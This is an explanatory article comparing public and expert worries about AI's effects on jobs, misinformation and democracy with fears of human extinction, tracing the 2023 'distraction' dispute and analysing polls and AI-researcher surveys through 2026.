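# Public concern about AI's effects on jobs and democracy, and how it compares with fear of extinction

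## The concerns, the people who voice them and the dispute of 2023

People have two broad kinds of worry about artificial intelligence (AI). *Social concerns* are about its effects on jobs, inequality, information, elections and the distribution of power. Others fear *existential risk*, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Many people have both fears, but since 2023 researchers and commentators have often presented them as competing. Some of them argue that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from harms AI already causes. This argument is the *distraction claim*. Some studies call these harms *immediate harms*, a term that covers bias, misinformation and job loss.

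Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023, partly because they feared losing work to AI. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the labor behind AI, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that studios were trying to buy permanent rights to an actor's AI replacement for a day's pay. The screenwriters, who were also on strike, feared that they would keep their work but in a worse form, with studios hiring them piecemeal to repair scripts drafted by a machine.

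One example of inequality is a Dutch case that Brauner and Chan recount in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Relying on AI risk profiles, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large sums back and pushed them into poverty. A lighter example, of misinformation, is the AI-made picture of Pope Francis in a stylish coat that circulated in early 2023. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* teased readers for having believed it for a second. AI experts also described the danger of a political campaign manipulating voters by gaming the algorithms that choose what people see online, which already favor whatever makes money. They were interviewed by two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who reported the interviews in Communications of the ACM. On concentrated power, Brauner and Chan point out that private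 companies control the computing power and the data, and so decide which risks everybody else will run.

The people who voice these worries have little else in common. In The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*, a group of AI researchers called superhuman AI speculative and pointed to the risks of decision-making systems already used in social media and the labor market. Economists argue over how AI will affect wages and employment. Unions raise their concerns in collective bargaining, where they negotiate binding contracts on pay and conditions with employers. The wider public mostly expresses its views in polls.

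### Older versions of the worry

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American auto workers' union. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control machinery, and he had refused to help. The letter, which appears online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes the small, cheap, fast computer he would have recommended. It would take numerical readings from light sensors and thermometers, send out numbers to move shafts and other equipment, and monitor the result. It could run a car assembly line, and would lead in time to a "factory without employees".

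Wiener thought that under the industrial ownership of the day the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers into the armed forces. He told Reuther that the union could either help to build the machines and keep the profits for labor or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support either course without pay. He also noted that these machines would replace human judgment, whereas earlier ones had replaced muscle.

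*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* finds that Wiener's forecast was partly right. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but over longer periods automation seems so far to have raised overall unemployment much less than Wiener feared. A forecast about AI could likewise be right about many particular workers and wrong about the economy as a whole.

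The next well-known warning came in March 1964, in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson titled "The Triple Revolution" (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and Ralph Helstein, president of the packinghouse workers' union. They argued that cybernation, their term for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between having a job and having an income. A machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. They estimated that more than eight million Americans wanted work and had none, about twice the official count.

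Their main remedy was an adequate income for everyone as a right. They also wanted unions to bargain for people whom machines had already put out of work, and the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of automation. The signatories held that democracy needs an economy that distributes wealth for the widest social benefit, and they hoped that people freed from dull work would have more time to take part in civic life.

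Johnson's office replied within weeks that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change, so the memorandum can hardly have prompted his request. Congress approved the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August, and the commission delivered its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a year and a half later.

Cybernation was only one of the three revolutions described in the 1964 memorandum. The other two were the demand for human rights and new weapons that could obliterate civilization. The signatories wrote mostly about jobs, but added that they did not underrate the other two revolutions. None of them seems to have thought that worrying about jobs took attention away from the threat to civilization, or the reverse.

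### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Institute's staff drafted it in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

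Two of the four questions in the pause letter's central passage are about social concerns, although people remember the letter as a document about runaway machines. The first two questions are whether to let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda and whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The other two are whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The letter later calls for well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

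Many signatories seem to have read it in that spirit. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed or surveyed 37 of them and found that many were not mainly worried about existential risk and did not expect a pause. All 37 worried about how much work AI would displace and how fast. They were a small group of experts willing to take part, out of more than 30,000 signatories, so the findings don't show what share of all signatories felt this way. They do show that signing the letter was poor evidence of a fear of extinction.

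The sharpest reply came from researchers the letter cited. Its first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On March 31 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, but called the rest fearmongering and hype. They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

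The four then named the dangers they did see: companies exploiting workers and taking data to make products that profit a handful of firms, a flood of synthetic media, and power gathering in a few hands. These overlap a good deal with the pause letter's worries about propaganda, jobs and democracy. The disagreement was more about who was to blame. In a longer passage, which Axbom (2023) quotes, the four argue that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility onto the machines, when it belongs to the people who build them. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the companies choose to make.

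Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the drafters had cited, fits neither side neatly, because she had argued that the AI of the day could already worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

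Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that the statement was deliberately brief so that people who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could still sign it. Its brevity also meant that it left out the March letter's concerns about jobs, propaganda and democracy, and extinction was the only AI risk it mentioned.

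### The distraction claim and the first replies

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the next day. It argued, in part, that if the industry leaders who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. In late June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender's article followed in August and later appeared in print under the blunter title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

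These critics made several charges, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. One concerns attention. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had already argued, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI affects now. A year later, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) gave the plainest account of how this might happen, which is that misinformation and the displacement of creative workers look trifling next to human annihilation.

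Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that the research reports of corporate AI labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cited the companies' voluntary promises to President Joe Biden that summer, which they called toothless. On their account, the wage theft, wrongful arrests and underpaid data labeling they listed would continue without much interference. Other critics complained that money and talent were going to the study of extinction.

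Another criticism concerned motive. *Nature*'s editors, quoted at length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), compared the talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. But companies may well profit from a warning that is correct, and according to Brauner and Chan, most signatories of the May statement were academics who did not work for industry.

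The earliest reply was that society can address both. On the same day as the Stochastic Parrots statement, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and harm to labor among its own worries in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and called the challenges "not mutually exclusive". Hendrycks took the same position in May, and *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by a group of AI scientists, did so later in the year. People alarmed about extinction were not the only ones who held this view. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to Biden who had signed a statement on present harms with Gebru, also thought that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

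Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered on the May statement, went further and argued that the two sets of problems have common causes. Engineers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them too early. They gave the example of an American health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending to measure need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them, though nobody had intended it to. They argued that a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal would fail for the same reason and do much more damage. Outside audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both sets of problems. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, on the other side of the dispute, recommends refocusing on present concerns,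 partly because that could also head off the long-term ones.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected to *Nature* on different grounds. In July he and a colleague circulated *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In a later article, Price gave the principle behind it, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Whether this principle helps to settle priorities is a separate question.

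*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how this exchange became a caricature of two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment". In the caricature, Ethics accuses Alignment of hijacking the conversation, and Alignment accuses Ethics of rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues think one real difference is over probability. One group expects that AI beyond human control will eventually be possible, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The paper finds a lot of agreement elsewhere, for example that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously and that governments should regulate them.

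The dispute continued into 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC in May that companies use grand warnings to distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of labor. The other side has moved a little, at least in what it puts first. In March the Future of Life Institute published a declaration that opens with companies replacing humans in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

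### What can count as evidence

Much of this can be checked, though no single method covers it all. Polls record what people say they feel, and open questions, which people answer in their own words, can produce different results from closed ones, which offer a fixed list or scale. Surveys of AI researchers collect the expectations of people who know the technology but have no special record in forecasting its effects on society. Economists build models that start from assumptions, often about *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not by itself mean job loss. Employment records show which jobs have disappeared, but rarely why. Union contracts and strikes show what workers will give up pay to get.

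On democracy, experimenters can measure whether a conversation with a chatbot shifts someone's opinion, but usually under conditions much more controlled than a campaign. Observers of real elections see real conditions but can't rerun the vote without AI for comparison. Researchers have also tested the distraction claim with experiments and counts of news stories.

Being worried about something, thinking it likely and ranking it first are easy to confuse. A person can dread nuclear war, think it improbable and still care most about the rent. Someone close to retirement may be sure that AI will take over their trade and not be bothered at all. Researchers use the word *salience* for how high people rank an issue among everything they care about. In its press release of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.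 That figure measures belief in a threat, but not how likely those people thought a catastrophe was, how much it troubled them, or whether they would have ranked it above their jobs. The distraction claim is largely about which concerns lose priority, so a poll that finds people worried about both jobs and extinction cannot settle it.

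## Polls of the public and of workers

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In a survey of 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

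The share of people who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, during ChatGPT's first year, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Within that steady total, some age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent. People 65 and over remain the most concerned, at 59 percent.

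Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. Results from two such surveys may differ because people changed their minds or because the questions were different.

### Jobs in the country as a whole

Pew also asked how AI will affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more, and 14 percent were not sure.

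Other pollsters get similar answers. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23 and asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease job opportunities, increase them, or not make much of a difference. Seventy percent said decrease, up from 56 percent in April 2025. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent the year before. Three questions with different wording and time spans produced results within ten points of each other, so phrasing is unlikely to explain the large majority.

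The polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic. In the Quinnipiac poll it was Generation Z, defined as people born between 1997 and 2008. Of them, 81 percent expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers and 57 percent of people born before 1946. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic than those under 30, by 84 percent to 75 percent. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults with the polling firm YouGov in mid-May, found that majorities of both young and old people expected job losses, but that young people were less likely to. CBS News suggested that this was because young people know AI better. Quinnipiac's data don't fit that explanation well, because its youngest respondents reported knowing more about AI than older generations did and were also the most pessimistic about jobs.

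Concern about jobs is growing, though its rank among concerns about AI is less clear. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup series, it rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year.

In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect fewer opportunities (78 percent to 61 percent). Answers varied little by education (73 percent of people with a four-year degree, 68 percent of those without), but income made some difference. The share was 63 percent in households earning more than $200,000 a year, compared with 72 percent in households below $50,000 and 76 percent in those between $50,000 and $100,000.

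Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, commissioned the largest of these surveys, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent, ahead of people losing the ability to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Job loss came first in every state, ranging from 57 percent in Mississippi to 71 percent in Iowa, and in both parties, at 67 percent among Democrats and 62 percent among Republicans. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more likely to be worried than people who had not gone beyond high school.

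Anthropic has a commercial and political stake in the subject. It mentioned its own policy proposals when it published the results, and a company that commissions a survey can influence the results by choosing which harms to list. It is not obvious which way this would push the answers, though, and some of the findings are unfavorable to the industry. Only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The scoring matters more, because Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or anything stronger, so the 64 percent includes a good deal of mild worry. The huge sample makes comparisons between states possible, but it can't correct for differences between people who join an online panel and people who don't.

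### One's own job

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. When Quinnipiac asked 800 employed respondents how concerned they were that AI might make their jobs obsolete, 10 percent were very concerned, 20 percent were somewhat concerned, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. The combined 30 percent was up from 21 percent in April 2025 but still 40 points below the share of adults who expected fewer opportunities for people in general.

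Expectations for the country and worries about one's own job also vary differently between groups. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect a decline in job opportunities (71 and 73 percent), but 32 percent of white-collar workers worried about their own jobs, against 22 percent of blue-collar workers. Generation Z was the most pessimistic about the country, but only 26 percent of its employed members worried about their own jobs, no more than average. Women were more worried than men (39 percent against 23 percent). The groups are small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap between men and women is less likely to be.

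Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, attributed the gap between expecting fewer jobs and fearing for one's own to people's reluctance to imagine themselves among the losers. That may be part of the explanation, but the two answers are also consistent. If AI were to eliminate one job in five, everyone who foresaw this would expect fewer jobs, and four out of five workers would be right not to fear for their own. To show that people are too optimistic about themselves, a researcher would have to follow the same workers over time and see who lost a job.

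Gallup has the longest record. Since 2017 it has asked employed Americans whether they worry that their own job will "become obsolete because of technology" in the near future (Gallup, 2023). In the latest poll, 27 percent were worried, up seven points from a year earlier, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). That is the highest yet and about double the 13 percent of 2017, according to a Malaysian news report on the poll, Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with one in five of those 45 and over.

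Almost all of the growth in this worry since 2021 has come from college graduates, whose office work chatbots can imitate. Between 2021 and 2023, Gallup reported, worry rose from 8 to 20 percent among graduates and was virtually unchanged at 24 percent among other workers. In August 2026 it was 29 percent among graduates and 25 percent among non-graduates. The question is about technology in general, however, so a warehouse worker who worries about robots also counts. The samples are also modest, with 491 employed adults in August 2023. If the 2026 sample was about that size, the seven-point rise is probably real, but it could easily have been four points or ten.

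Fear for one's household falls in the middle. According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026), 53 percent of 4,531 adults surveyed by Ipsos in early June feared that they or someone they live with could lose a job to AI. This is higher than the figure for one's own job, partly because the question covers more people. Young and old people were about equally likely to have this fear, as were graduates and non-graduates, but it was more common among Democrats (61 percent) than Republicans (47 percent).

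Across two surveys, a larger share of workers worried about losing their job to AI within a year than thought it likely within five. In a Gallup survey of early 2026, described in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, 18 percent of employees thought it likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, as did 23 percent in organizations that had adopted AI. The survey covered 23,717 employees, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) covered 1,000 adults and asked about 2026 alone. Twenty-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would take their job that year. Because 28 percent said they did not work, about a third of those with jobs were concerned.

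| Source | Who answered | What they expected or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with Bentley University | adults | fewer US jobs within 10 years | 79% |
| McClain and Park | adults | fewer US jobs within 20 years | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | adults | fewer job opportunities for people | 70% |
| Reuters | adults | someone in the household out of work | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University | employed adults | own job becoming obsolete because of AI | 30% |
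| Saad | employed adults | own job becoming obsolete because of technology | 27% |
| SAN | employees | own job likely to go within five years | 18% |

### Does using AI calm people down?

Two of these surveys seem to conflict on whether people who use AI more worry less about losing their jobs. In Anthropic's survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use it at all. Anthropic suggested that using AI might build useful skills or reveal the technology's limits. But Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found almost the opposite in four waves of Gallup data collected between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to fear that their job would be eliminated within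 five years.

The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain this. Anthropic asked about job loss as one harm on a list and compared daily users with people who never use AI, a group that probably includes many who dislike it. Makridis asked about workers' own jobs and compared frequent with occasional users. A copywriter who uses a chatbot every day may well fear for copywriting while expecting the wider economy to cope. People in occupations with high exposure also have more reason both to use AI and to fear it, so neither result shows that using AI increases or reduces worry. In Makridis's study, frequent users were more anxious except where their employer had well-structured management practices.

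These polls don't show whether the fears are correct. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults about the economy between September 28 and October 4, 2026, and *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) compares the results with the state of the labor market. Forty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs, up from 27 percent in July 2022 and the highest share since Pew began asking. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Yet new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, a level rarely seen since the 1960s.

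The public was not necessarily wrong. Hiring was weak even though layoffs were rare, so people looking for work had good reason to be gloomy, whatever part AI played in that. And one autumn's data can't disprove a forecast for the next 20 years. The polls measure expectations, which people form from the news, their politics and their own workplace. Employment records are needed to show whether jobs have actually been lost.

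### Elections and information

Americans agree to an unusual extent about AI's effect on elections. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,591 adults between March 2 and 4 and found that 85 percent thought it likely or very likely that political content created by AI would spread misleading information about the elections. The share was above 80 percent among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

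A high number was almost guaranteed, because respondents could agree if they believed only that some AI content somewhere would mislead, which hardly anyone could doubt in 2026. The 85 percent who agreed did not necessarily expect the content to fool many people or change a result. When Marist asked for the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, 26 percent chose misleading information of any kind, behind voter fraud at 33 percent and just ahead of voter suppression at 24 percent. In January 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, misleading information was the top choice, at 35 percent. Republicans now worry most about fraud and Democrats about suppression, and only independents put misleading information first.

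AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked more precisely how AI would affect people's knowledge. AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10. Thirty-four percent thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true, 22 percent thought it would make it easier, and 43 percent expected no difference. Answers were similar when the question was about correcting false information before it spreads widely. But 46 percent thought AI would make it easier to understand complicated information or problems, while 22 percent thought it would make it harder.

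Trust in information from AI is low but has not been falling. Seven percent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what AI chatbots tell them about the government, the lowest figure for any of the 15 sources listed. But the share with little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable fell from 64 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI's effect on how they get information went from 52 to 47 percent, a change within the margin of error. Over roughly the same period, people became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Fifty-two percent expected it to do more to hurt than to help over the next ten years, up from 44 percent in a separate survey in September 2025. Concern about information is therefore probably not the main reason for the growing pessimism.

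In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video or recording from one generated by AI. Twenty-eight percent said that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. In Generation Z, 76 percent were confident and 38 percent had shared such a video, while among people born before 1946 the figures were 21 and 12 percent. These results give some reason to doubt people's confidence, but they don't show who is easiest to fool, because young people probably share more videos and nobody can report a fake they never discovered.

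When asked about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 38 percent of respondents favored a federal ban, 45 percent favored mandatory disclosure, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. Democrats leaned a little toward a ban and Republicans toward disclosure.

### The United States and other countries

Almost all of this evidence is American. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) compares Pew's American results with its surveys in 24 other countries. In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and concern was lower in many of the other countries.

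Respondents have to weigh one feeling against another, which makes countries harder to compare. A country's share of concerned people can be low because its citizens fear little or because they hope for a lot, so two countries with equal fear of job loss could have quite different shares. Translation may also matter, since the word for "concerned" is milder in some languages than in others.

Questions about work are even harder to compare. Half of British adults were concerned about AI's effect on their job in the summer of 2025, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Polls* (2025). In the United States, 30 percent of workers told Quinnipiac that their jobs might become obsolete. The British question was broader because it covered any impact on a job, and respondents' main worries included changes to their terms and conditions as well as losing the job. British workers may be more worried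 than American ones, but these two polls can't establish it.

### Concern and salience

Polls about AI draw respondents' attention to it, but in July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI as one of several economic issues. Forty-nine percent were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, fewer than were very concerned about the cost of healthcare (69 percent), food and consumer goods (66 percent), housing (64 percent), gasoline (56 percent) or electricity (54 percent). Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI (53 percent versus 45 percent).

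Almost no one names AI when a poll offers no list of answers. Every month Gallup asks Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults from July 1 to 19, 2026, and fewer than half a percent gave an answer categorized as "advancement of computers/technology". The category reached 1 percent only once between January and July. Some people who are afraid of AI may have answered "jobs", but only 1 percent named unemployment in July and 2 percent named the gap between rich and poor. Elections and democracy drew 4 percent, and poor leadership in government came first with 28 percent.

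The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

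An issue can rank third and still matter a great deal to people, so saying they "don't care" is an overstatement. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned it. Other explanations fit equally well. People may think extinction is far off, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Some may tell a pollster it is "likely" without thinking much about it.

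The same figures suggest that most voters who rank AI as a top issue are concerned about something other than extinction, perhaps jobs. If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent did both. Since 6 percent put AI in their top two issues, roughly 4 percent did so without thinking extinction likely, though rounding matters with numbers this small.

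The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults for Reuters, 71 percent feared that too many people would lose their jobs permanently, and 58 percent agreed that AI *could* risk the future of humankind, according to Quartz's *Most Americans worry AI will permanently displace workers, poll finds*. The 58 percent is more than twice the share who told The Argument that extinction was *likely*. In Anthropic's survey, where respondents marked which harms concerned them personally, a rogue AI destroying civilization came last of 20, with 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

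After three years of prominent warnings about extinction, the public still worries more about jobs and misinformation, so the warnings have not pushed those concerns out of people's minds. But people might have worried about jobs and misinformation even more without the warnings. The claim that the warnings are a distraction is also about the attention of legislators, journalists and funders, which polls of the public don't measure.

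## Surveys of AI researchers and other scientists

Two large surveys asked AI researchers different questions about existential risk, so their results can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 percent. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), reports that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The first result led to headlines in January 2024 about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. The second team, at University College London, offers its figure as a corrective to that kind of talk.

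### A probability and a top worry

In October 2023, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts in Berkeley, and her team surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. They invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. The second asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The third asked how likely future AI advances were to cause it within 100 years, and the median was 5 percent.

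The higher median for the version about control looks odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways together, but the answers to the two versions differed only slightly. Of the people who got the version about control, 51 percent answered 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent for the first version. People tend to answer in round numbers, so this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

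In a separate question, 1,345 participants rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video made with AI), ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seventy-nine percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent of worsening economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. For near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, the share was 47 percent.

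The London team ran its survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people chosen at random from people with recent AI papers in an online archive. It analyzed 4,260 responses. Of those respondents, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

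A researcher can believe, without contradiction, that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity someday and is certain to fill the next election campaign with fake content. This person would give Grace's team the median answer and might well write "misinformation" for the London team.

The two surveys produced similar results where their questions were similar. The London survey also included a closed question about possible harms. Misinformation again came first, at 77 percent, followed by the use of personal data without consent (65 percent) and cybercrime (59 percent), according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. In both surveys, more researchers worried about false information than about runaway AI, and the surveys look so different because of the probability question.

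### Regrouping the London answers

The 3 percent also depends on how finely the London team divided the answers, and combining related codes gives a different result. The code for existential risk, which covers answers such as a rogue AI taking over, is close to several others, including alignment and control (making AI act in line with human values and keeping it under human control) and disempowerment (the loss of human agency). The code for jobs is also close to others, such as inequality and deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI).

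| Broad group | Codes and their shares of answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, safety 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% | 12.0% |
| Jobs | impact on jobs 7.1%, inequality 3.8%, deskilling 2.3% | 13.2% |
| Information and power | misinformation 8.8%, power concentration 3.9%, manipulation 1.9% | 14.6% |

These sums are upper bounds, because one answer could receive up to three codes. For example, an answer expressing fear that people would fail to align AI and that it would then kill everyone could count under both alignment and existential risk. The shares of all 51 codes add up to about 137 percent, so the average answer had about 1.4 codes.

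O'Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate shares for these four codes add up to 26.8 percent, so double counting added about two points. If the codes in the first row of the table overlap to the same degree, the true figure for that row is around 11 percent. It could be lower, because existential risk and alignment probably appear together more often than misuse and overuse do. It is at least 4 percent, the share of the largest code in the row.

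Researchers named jobs about twice as often as existential risk under the narrow codes, but the two are nearly level under the broad groups. Few researchers named extinction as their top worry, but the survey doesn't show that fear of losing control of AI is a fringe view. The first row is also a loose measure of fear of extinction. The paper's sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't clearly express that fear. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.) Even by this measure, at least 88 percent of answers were about something else. The two rows of social concerns together make up as much as 28 percent.

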